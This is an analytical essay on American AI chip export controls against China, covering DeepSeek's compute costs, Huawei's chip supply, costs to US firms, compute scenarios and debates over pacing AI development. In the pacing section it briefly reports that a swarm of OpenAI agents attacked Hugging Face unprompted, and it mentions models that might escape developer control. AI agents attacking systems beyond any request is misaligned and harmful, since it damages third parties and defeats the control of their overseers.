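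The figure came from the technical report on V3, the model underlying R1. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of use on its H800 chips and assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million.

The $6 million covers the final training of V3, which took less than two months on 2,048 chips. The V3 report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips and the further training that turned V3 into R1. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) suggests that the final run may be a fifth or less of the compute that a developer uses on a model. Comparing the $6 million with an American company's whole budget was therefore a mistake.

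V3 was still very efficient. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, times the number of training tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is about a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights.

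Critics of the controls see DeepSeek's V3 as proof that scarcity made Chinese engineers better. According to Fortune (2026), limited computing power forced them to find more efficient methods, which then let them cut prices. Jensen Huang said much the same when he ran Nvidia, though he had a financial interest in selling chips. This plausibly explains DeepSeek's engineering, since the company put a lot of work into compensating for the H800's slower links between chips. But rivals with more chips can use efficient methods too, and DeepSeek published many of its own. Efficiency therefore narrows the gap only while rivals fail to copy those methods, or if extra computing power stops being useful.

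Supporters reply that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China because of the mistake in the first limits. V3 is therefore weak evidence of what DeepSeek could have done if the H800 had needed a licence from the start.

Supporters also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In 2024 he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, and had never been money. In 2026 he told investors at a meeting that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", according to minutes described in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. A supposed transcript of the meeting then spread online. Days later DeepSeek suspended its next fundraising round, Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

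Liang had some reason to stress the chip shortage, since it let him explain DeepSeek's lag without blaming its research, and he was asking investors for money to buy more computing power. Still, he described the shortage in private, and he had said the same publicly two years earlier, when he wasn't raising money. DeepSeek also had no trouble finding investors. The Low Down reports that its first outside round, worth 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), was fully subscribed, with 40% coming from Liang himself.

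According to the transcript, DeepSeek was allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cunningham thinks this ratio is reasonable for answering users. For training, he estimates that Nvidia's latest Blackwell chip is eight to ten times as fast as Huawei's Ascend, because training needs more arithmetic and more constant communication between chips. At Liang's ratio, the allocation has about as much computing power as 10,000 Nvidia H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025, though DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips.

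It is unclear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, which it released in April 2026. The company had adapted the model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that Huawei chips were used for some of the training. But "training" can mean the enormous first stage or the later refinements, many of which resemble ordinary use of a model. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Ascends could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the refinement, but that there is no evidence they did the first stage. DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, but according to Epoch AI, it could not complete the run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

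### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

China began trying to replace American chips years before the controls, so the controls cannot have started that effort, although critics argue that they gave China the push it needed. China set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and Huawei released the first version of CANN, its alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software, in 2018. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also dates the effort to well before the AI boom.

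The controls very likely sped up parts of the Chinese chip industry's development. Before 2022, Chinese developers had little reason to struggle with CANN, Huawei's software for programming its AI chips, because they could buy Nvidia chips that worked better. Once the best Nvidia chips became illegal to buy, Huawei gained customers who report faults, share their model designs and help improve the software. CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips, also gained. Its shares rose almost 500% on their first day of trading in the summer of 2026, and ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it.

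The best evidence of progress comes from the food delivery company Meituan, which says it trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators without having to repeat any of the work. Cunningham considers this feasible. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, which comes to about 10^25 operations, three times as many as V3. At typical rates of efficiency and failure, 50,000 Ascend 910B-class chips could do this in about 33 days. Independent tests, however, put LongCat well below the leading models.

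Cunningham also estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could train a model the size of Kimi K3 in about 49 days, or between 33 and 146 days depending on how reliable the system was. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory do it in five days. He thinks the controls may increasingly affect how Chinese companies design their models more than whether they can build them.

But researchers who took apart Huawei's 910C accelerator found memory from South Korea and, as in the 910B, processor dies from TSMC. China's apparent self-sufficiency in 2025 and 2026 therefore depends partly on foreign parts that Chinese companies stockpiled or obtained illegally. Chinese companies will probably not make lithography machines that can replace ASML's best until after 2030. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western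 chips for training for at least the next few years.

The two kinds of controls probably had opposite effects on Huawei. Withholding Nvidia's chips gave it guaranteed customers, while withholding chipmaking machines and memory limited how many chips it could make for them. A government that wanted to avoid encouraging Chinese self-sufficiency would therefore have had a stronger case for restricting machines and memory than for restricting chips, which is close to what Khan proposed in 2020.

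### What American firms lost

Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere, studied American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls in *Securing Technological Leadership?*. In the weeks after an announcement, the suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% more than the market would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion. The suppliers also borrowed less from banks, became less profitable and employed fewer people.

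The suppliers also tended to stop selling to other Chinese customers, including ones under no restriction, and the study found no sign that they replaced them with customers at home or in friendly countries. This conflicts with the idea of a small yard, since the controls discouraged trade that the government had said it wanted to leave alone. But the study covers export controls on Chinese companies in general, so it cannot isolate the cost of the AI chip rules. The fall in share prices also reflects investors' fears, which may have exceeded the companies' eventual losses.

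Nvidia also lost sales, and after the H20 ban of April 2025 it estimated the lost revenue at about $8 billion for the following quarter. But its annual revenue had grown from $27 billion in the year ending January 2023 to $130 billion in the year ending January 2025, and it has continued to rise. Other customers bought the chips that China could not. There is no sign that Nvidia had to cut research because it lost profits from China, which Laskai and Sacks had feared in 2018 would happen to other chip companies.

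Nvidia's growth does not compensate a small supplier that lost its main Chinese customer. Foreign toolmakers may also face costs later, because Chinese fabs rushed to buy machines before each new rule, which initially brought some sales forward. If Chinese toolmakers use their protected home market to catch up, the foreign companies could lose that market permanently.

### What would have happened without the controls?

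China provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, including sales of gaming chips. If it could buy a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output without the controls, it would receive 4.6 million H100-equivalents in one year, well over its present stock. Most of these would otherwise have gone to American buyers, since Nvidia can't make chips any faster. The ratio of American to Chinese computing power would therefore shrink both because China had more chips and because America had fewer.

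Chinese companies might not have bought that many. The order would amount to about 1.8 million B300s and cost some $74 billion. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House Select Committee on the CCP, attributes China's shortage to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. But Chinese companies might have planned to spend more if they had been free to buy the best chips.

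The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips would also have more than doubled ChinaTalk's total. But Nvidia probably sold China fewer than 100,000, partly because Beijing held back imports. So China might have limited its own purchases even without American controls, though it might have felt less need to if the United States had never cut it off.

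Timing makes the effects of the controls even harder to judge. Chinese developers were training on H800s long after the first rule, and Huawei was still using foreign memory almost two years after the rule meant to stop it. The results of 2023 to 2025 therefore reflect a much weaker policy than the written rules. The memory shortage began to have its full effect only in 2026, as the government approved H200 sales and then restricted renting. If the compute gap widens in 2027, researchers will have trouble telling which of these changes caused it.

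Rhodium Group projects American and Chinese compute under two scenarios. In one, Trump bargains with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. In the other, the government strictly enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2030 under each scenario.

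| American policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

The ratio would peak at seven in 2027 under bargaining, and reach twelve that year under strict enforcement. For any given level of Chinese production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But in the most serious form of the critics' argument, strict controls cause China's expansion to succeed. The ratio would then be five, the same as if Washington had bargained and China had struggled. The evidence on production mostly goes against this argument for now, because Huawei already has customers and government support, but is held back by a shortage of memory and by SMIC's lack of access to better machines.

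## How large a lead is worth having: the competing arguments

In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, the United States has between three and seventeen times as much computing power as China. Whether the larger lead is worth the sacrifices it requires depends on what a country can do with it. McGuire and Chhabra want the lead to be as large as possible. Jensen Huang would give up part of it to keep China buying American chips, and Mallaby thinks the country that puts AI to use fastest will gain the most, even if its models are slightly worse.

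### The case for the largest possible lead

The boldest argument for a large lead concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build its next generation. Rhodium Group treats this as a matter of degree. Laboratories have used AI for years to write code and tune chips. Models cannot yet build their successors without human help, which would be full self-improvement, but they may be able to soon. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it has become better at building AI.

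A simple model shows how this could make a lead of a few months more valuable. Suppose American developers are m months away from some very advanced system, China is six months behind them, and ability grows in proportion to 1/m. American AI is then better than Chinese AI by a factor of

(m + 6) ÷ m.

The factor is 1.25 with 24 months to go, 2 with six months to go and 7 with one month to go, even though China is never more than six months behind. If ability doubled every six months instead, the factor would stay at 2.

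Real progress would run into limits before the formula reached infinity, and China would make the same rapid progress six months later. The United States would therefore keep its advantage only if it used those six months to act, such as by blocking China's project, or if it kept improving its AI faster than China. More chips would help it improve faster because it could run more AI researchers. The head of one major laboratory told Mallaby two or three years ago that it didn't matter if the controls leaked or failed to last, because the United States only had to slow China down for three or four years. That theory implies an end date for the policy, but Sullivan never gave one.

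McGuire says the Biden administration never based its policy on such an explosion. He thinks a larger lead is better whatever happens, unless slowing China clearly hurts the United States. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire*, he compares the two countries on five inputs to AI. China has four times as many engineers, at least as much data, and companies that tend to adopt new technology faster. Neither country is far ahead in algorithms. Hardware is the only input in which either has a really big advantage, so he would use it to widen the lead. He thinks China may not have enough chips by 2027 or 2028 for a frontier training run of reasonable length.

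Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He also said the Biden administration had not acted decisively or rapidly enough. This was partly self-criticism, because he had helped design the administration's controls. But by then he worked for Anthropic, which benefits if its Chinese competitors are short of chips.

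McGuire's claim that more is always better is hard to dispute if extending the lead has no drawbacks. If it does, they have to be weighed against the value of the extra months. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which abilities a country leads in, by how much and for how long. Chinese hacking tools that American defences could not detect would be a grave danger, but China moving up one place on a general ranking of models would not. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, a particularly dangerous form of the security dilemma. If he is right, a larger lead makes the United States less safe beyond a certain point.

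McGuire admits that as American models improve, Chinese developers who train on those models' answers get better material, so China would also advance while American AI improved itself. He takes this as a reason to tighten all the other controls.

### The case for keeping China dependent

Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, considers self-improvement a normal step in AI development. He and David Sacks, one of Trump's technology advisers, have favoured selling China good chips, but not the best ones. They argue that China will get AI chips somehow. If it buys them from Nvidia, Chinese programmers keep writing software for CUDA, Huawei loses customers it needs to improve, and Nvidia earns money to develop its next chip. American developers still get the newest chips first, and Washington can threaten to stop the sales.

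Much of this argument comes from the old sliding scale, including the claim that sales pay for research, and the H200 sales roughly fitted that policy. But officials in the 1990s mostly treated such sales as ordinary trade, while Huang's side treats Chinese dependence as an advantage in itself. The sliding scale also applied to chip-making equipment. But a country that can buy good equipment can eventually make its own chips instead of buying them, so anyone who wants China to stay dependent should want strict controls on equipment. The Trump administration has mostly kept those controls.

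The argument about research money was stronger when chip companies had trouble finding customers. McGuire points out that AI chips are now scarce, and that they use so much memory that phones, televisions and computers have become more expensive. Nvidia can sell nearly every chip it makes, so selling one to China mostly means not selling it to someone else.

Selling chips also gives Washington less leverage than it might seem, because a buyer keeps the chips it already has. McGuire therefore expects a ban to take a few years to have its full effect. Renting would suit Huang's purpose better because a cloud company can cut off a customer at once. Mallaby objects that Chinese customers can use front accounts, so the company first has to identify them. In Rhodium Group's bargaining scenario, Chinese developers rent through the large American cloud companies, which could make the developers easier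 to identify. The November 2026 rule allows this only if the chips are in the United States or officials license large rentals abroad.

The hardest problem for Huang's side is that China has to agree to depend on American chips. Beijing held back H200 imports because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, agrees with Chhabra that China's drive to make its own chips began before the controls. If so, selling China chips is unlikely to end it. Huang's side can fairly reply that Chinese companies would rather have Nvidia's chips, and that every ban makes it easier for Beijing to overrule them.

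### The case for wide use

Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but now has doubts. He thinks being three to six months behind at the frontier matters less than how quickly and cleverly a country builds AI into real work. A law firm that wants to use a new model has to get its clients' permission, protect their data from hackers and settle many agreements. An AI that improves its own code in a laboratory doesn't speed up any of these steps. He therefore doubts that the first country to develop self-improving AI will automatically win.

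In Sullivan's summary, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the longer-term case that productivity growth begins with building new technology but depends on the rest of the economy adopting it. Sullivan adds that the Soviet Union failed at this during the Cold War, while the United States succeeded.

McGuire partly agrees. He says that if the United States is a year ahead but takes a year longer than China to put AI into its military systems, the result is a tie. In other words,

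lead in use = lead at the frontier − extra time needed to adopt.

If the United States takes 12 months longer than China to adopt AI, the average lead of seven months since 2023 would leave China five months ahead in use, while a lead of 24 months would leave the United States a year ahead. McGuire takes this as an argument for a larger lead, and thinks that no difference in adoption could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. But in this formula, a month saved on adoption is worth as much as a month gained at the frontier. If it is easier to shorten Pentagon purchasing by six months than to set China back six months with export controls, the United States should start with purchasing.

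How much a lead matters also depends on the task. James Lindsay, who interviewed McGuire for the council, asked what use a better American system would be if China's were good enough to find American submarines. McGuire answered that when AI systems are used against each other, as in an attack on a computer network, the better one may win. Both can be right, because a lead does little to stop a rival from doing what its AI can already do, but it can be decisive in a direct contest.

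These arguments are weaker against chip controls on China, since a shortage of chips limits the use of AI as well as research. They are stronger against restrictions on other countries, such as the diffusion rule's quotas, which would have slowed the spread of American AI. Sullivan now combines the two views. He calls the idea of a race to a finish line "misleading and counterproductive" and wants the government to help sell American technology abroad. But he thinks relaxing the chip controls means "voluntarily surrendering one of the most decisive advantages" the United States has.

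### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

In January 2026 Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Foreign Affairs. They argue that people who disagree about AI policy often have different futures in mind. They ask three questions:

- Will AI progress speed up toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will it level off for a long time?
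- Will it be hard or easy for a rival to copy breakthroughs?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or does it plan to copy American advances and sell them cheaply?

Three questions with two possible answers each give eight worlds. Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls only in the four where China is racing. The last column is an assessment based on their descriptions.

| World | Superintelligence? | Copying | China racing? | What they recommend or expect | Case for the largest lead |
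|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Controls "to the limits of enforceability" | Very strong |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | The United States alone at the top; protect models, chips and talent | Moderate, in case China starts racing |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Prepare defences; controls buy time, unless China has its own good chips | Weak to moderate |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | A brief American lead; use it to build defences | Weak |
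| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Controls stay valuable but must not hinder sales abroad | Fairly strong |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | A comfortable lead; concentrate on safety and public benefits | Weak |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | A contest to spread AI; controls help less and may do harm | Very weak |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | A contest for customers, as with 5G networks | Very weak |

The question about copying matters at least as much as the one about superintelligence. Controls are valuable in World 5, where superintelligence never comes, but could be useless in World 3, where it does. The evidence on copying is mixed so far. Models look fairly easy to copy, but the hardware for running them on a large scale looks hard to copy.

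The answers also affect one another. Export controls can make copying harder, and Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, which would end World 2. If all three answers were independent coin tosses, World 1 would have a one-in-eight chance. It is probably more likely than that if signs of superintelligence would make China race.

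Sullivan and Feldman suggest planning for the most likely world, guarding against the worst ones, and asking which policies a government could reverse. Chip controls are fairly easy to reverse, since officials can allow sales next year but can't take back chips they have let China buy. But lifting the controls would not easily win back Chinese customers who had rebuilt their software around Huawei's chips.

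This position is more cautious than the one Sullivan took in his 2022 speech, where he set the same goal regardless of how the future turned out. He is no milder about particular decisions. Weeks before the essay came out, he called the H200 sales "nuts".

### Should controls be looser if superintelligence is far off?

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) uses the framework to defend those sales. It argues that strict controls might make sense if superintelligence were close and only the best American chips could produce it. In its view, however, AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall", models have become hard to tell apart, and further progress will come from useful applications. It concludes that strict controls would shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market without much benefit.

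AI progress sped up during 2026 instead of hitting a wall, and AI itself did a growing share of the work. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, since progress could still level off, but it removes the main reason Brookings gave for loosening the controls. Readers who accepted that strict controls make sense when superintelligence is close now have more reason to support them.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premise. Even if progress had levelled off, the United States could have been in World 5, where copying is hard, China is racing and export controls remain valuable. Brookings's conclusion requires copying to be easy as well. Its evidence for this includes the success of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open models and GLM-5, a strong coding model that the Chinese company Zhipu built using Huawei chips. That evidence still counts after the events of 2026, but it shows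 that China can make good models, not that it has enough chips to run them for everyone who wants them.

### Can the United States slow down only if China does?

Since September 2026 Amodei has argued that American companies should slow, but not stop, the improvement of their models so that safety research can keep up. He calls this pacing. He was alarmed by faster progress and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries.

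Amodei would allow a slowdown only as long as the American lead over China, because a longer one would let Chinese projects pull ahead. He therefore wants the United States to withhold chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from training on American models' answers without permission, and guard its laboratories better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei backs three bills to strengthen those controls.

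This turns the older argument that a lead provides time for safety into a limit on how much time Americans may take. If the United States halved its speed of progress, a seven-month lead would last as follows.

| American speed | Chinese speed | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Full | 14 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 28 months |
| Half | Half | Indefinitely |

Slowing China by a quarter would double the time available. But Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous, and even one year is longer than the measured lead. Under his own rule, the United States could delay that long only if it first widened the lead or if China slowed down too.

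Parrack thinks the United States can pace its AI development because its real advantage is in computing power, which a few months' delay would not remove. One objection he considers is that the export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. His case therefore also depends on keeping chips from China.

mtslive's *America First* suggests that if Chinese models improve largely by learning from public American ones, slowing American releases might slow both countries without a treaty. In the table's terms, if half of Chinese progress came from American models, halving the American speed would reduce China's to three-quarters, the same effect as quite successful controls. The post calls this speculation, and Chinese laboratories have invented methods that American ones now use. Still, people who say both that China mostly copies and that it would race ahead if the United States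 slowed down need to explain how both can be true.

The main objection to Amodei's plan is that it makes American restraint depend on holding China back. A model that might escape its developers' control is equally dangerous whether China is one month or twelve months behind, but his rule allows much less caution when the lead is one month. If smuggling increased or a president approved more chip sales, American companies would have to speed up again. Amodei could answer that a Chinese system built without precautions is also dangerous, and that an American slowdown would not make it safer.

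Holding China back may also make an agreement with it less likely. Shultz (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei is inflaming relations with the country whose help the United States most needs on AI safety. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts say that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate aim to contain China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling", and to trade it for a pacing deal that binds both countries. This can work only if China expects something in return, so it matters whether Washington would ever relax the controls as part of a deal.

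Mallaby thinks the United States may have missed a chance in 2022 to treat the spread of dangerous AI to terrorists and rogue states as the main threat and ask China to help control it. McGuire replies that he and his colleagues considered this but thought managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than having a large lead. They also thought that Chinese leaders regard arms control as something the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union. But he does not rule out narrow cooperation. During the Cold War, Americans quietly worked with the Soviets on locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from using a nuclear weapon. A similar agreement would not require either country to give up its lead, though it also would not slow anyone down.

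### The facts in dispute

The two sides also have different values and interests, but much of the disagreement is about facts.

- **Does self-improvement outrun copying?** If it does, Chinese models should fall further behind American ones in 2027. If the lag stays near seven months, copying is keeping up. Laboratories would have to disclose what their unreleased models can do, or outsiders could miss a growing gap.
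- **How much Chinese progress comes from American models?** The mtslive post proposes estimating this for each new release. A high share would strengthen the case for pacing without a treaty, and for protecting models as well as chips.
- **Do Nvidia's sales replace Chinese chips or add to them?** Huang's argument requires them to replace a good many. In 2026 Huawei was short of memory, not customers, so more Nvidia chips would mostly have added to China's total. That could change once Chinese memory production catches up.
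- **How long does each country take to put a new model to use?** McGuire's one-year delay was hypothetical. With real figures for the armed forces and major industries, officials could tell whether faster adoption or tighter controls would gain them more.
- **Would China limit its own AI, and for what price?** McGuire thought there was no chance of this in 2022. Mallaby has since met Chinese academics and company heads who take the control of AI seriously, but they do not decide what Beijing would sign.
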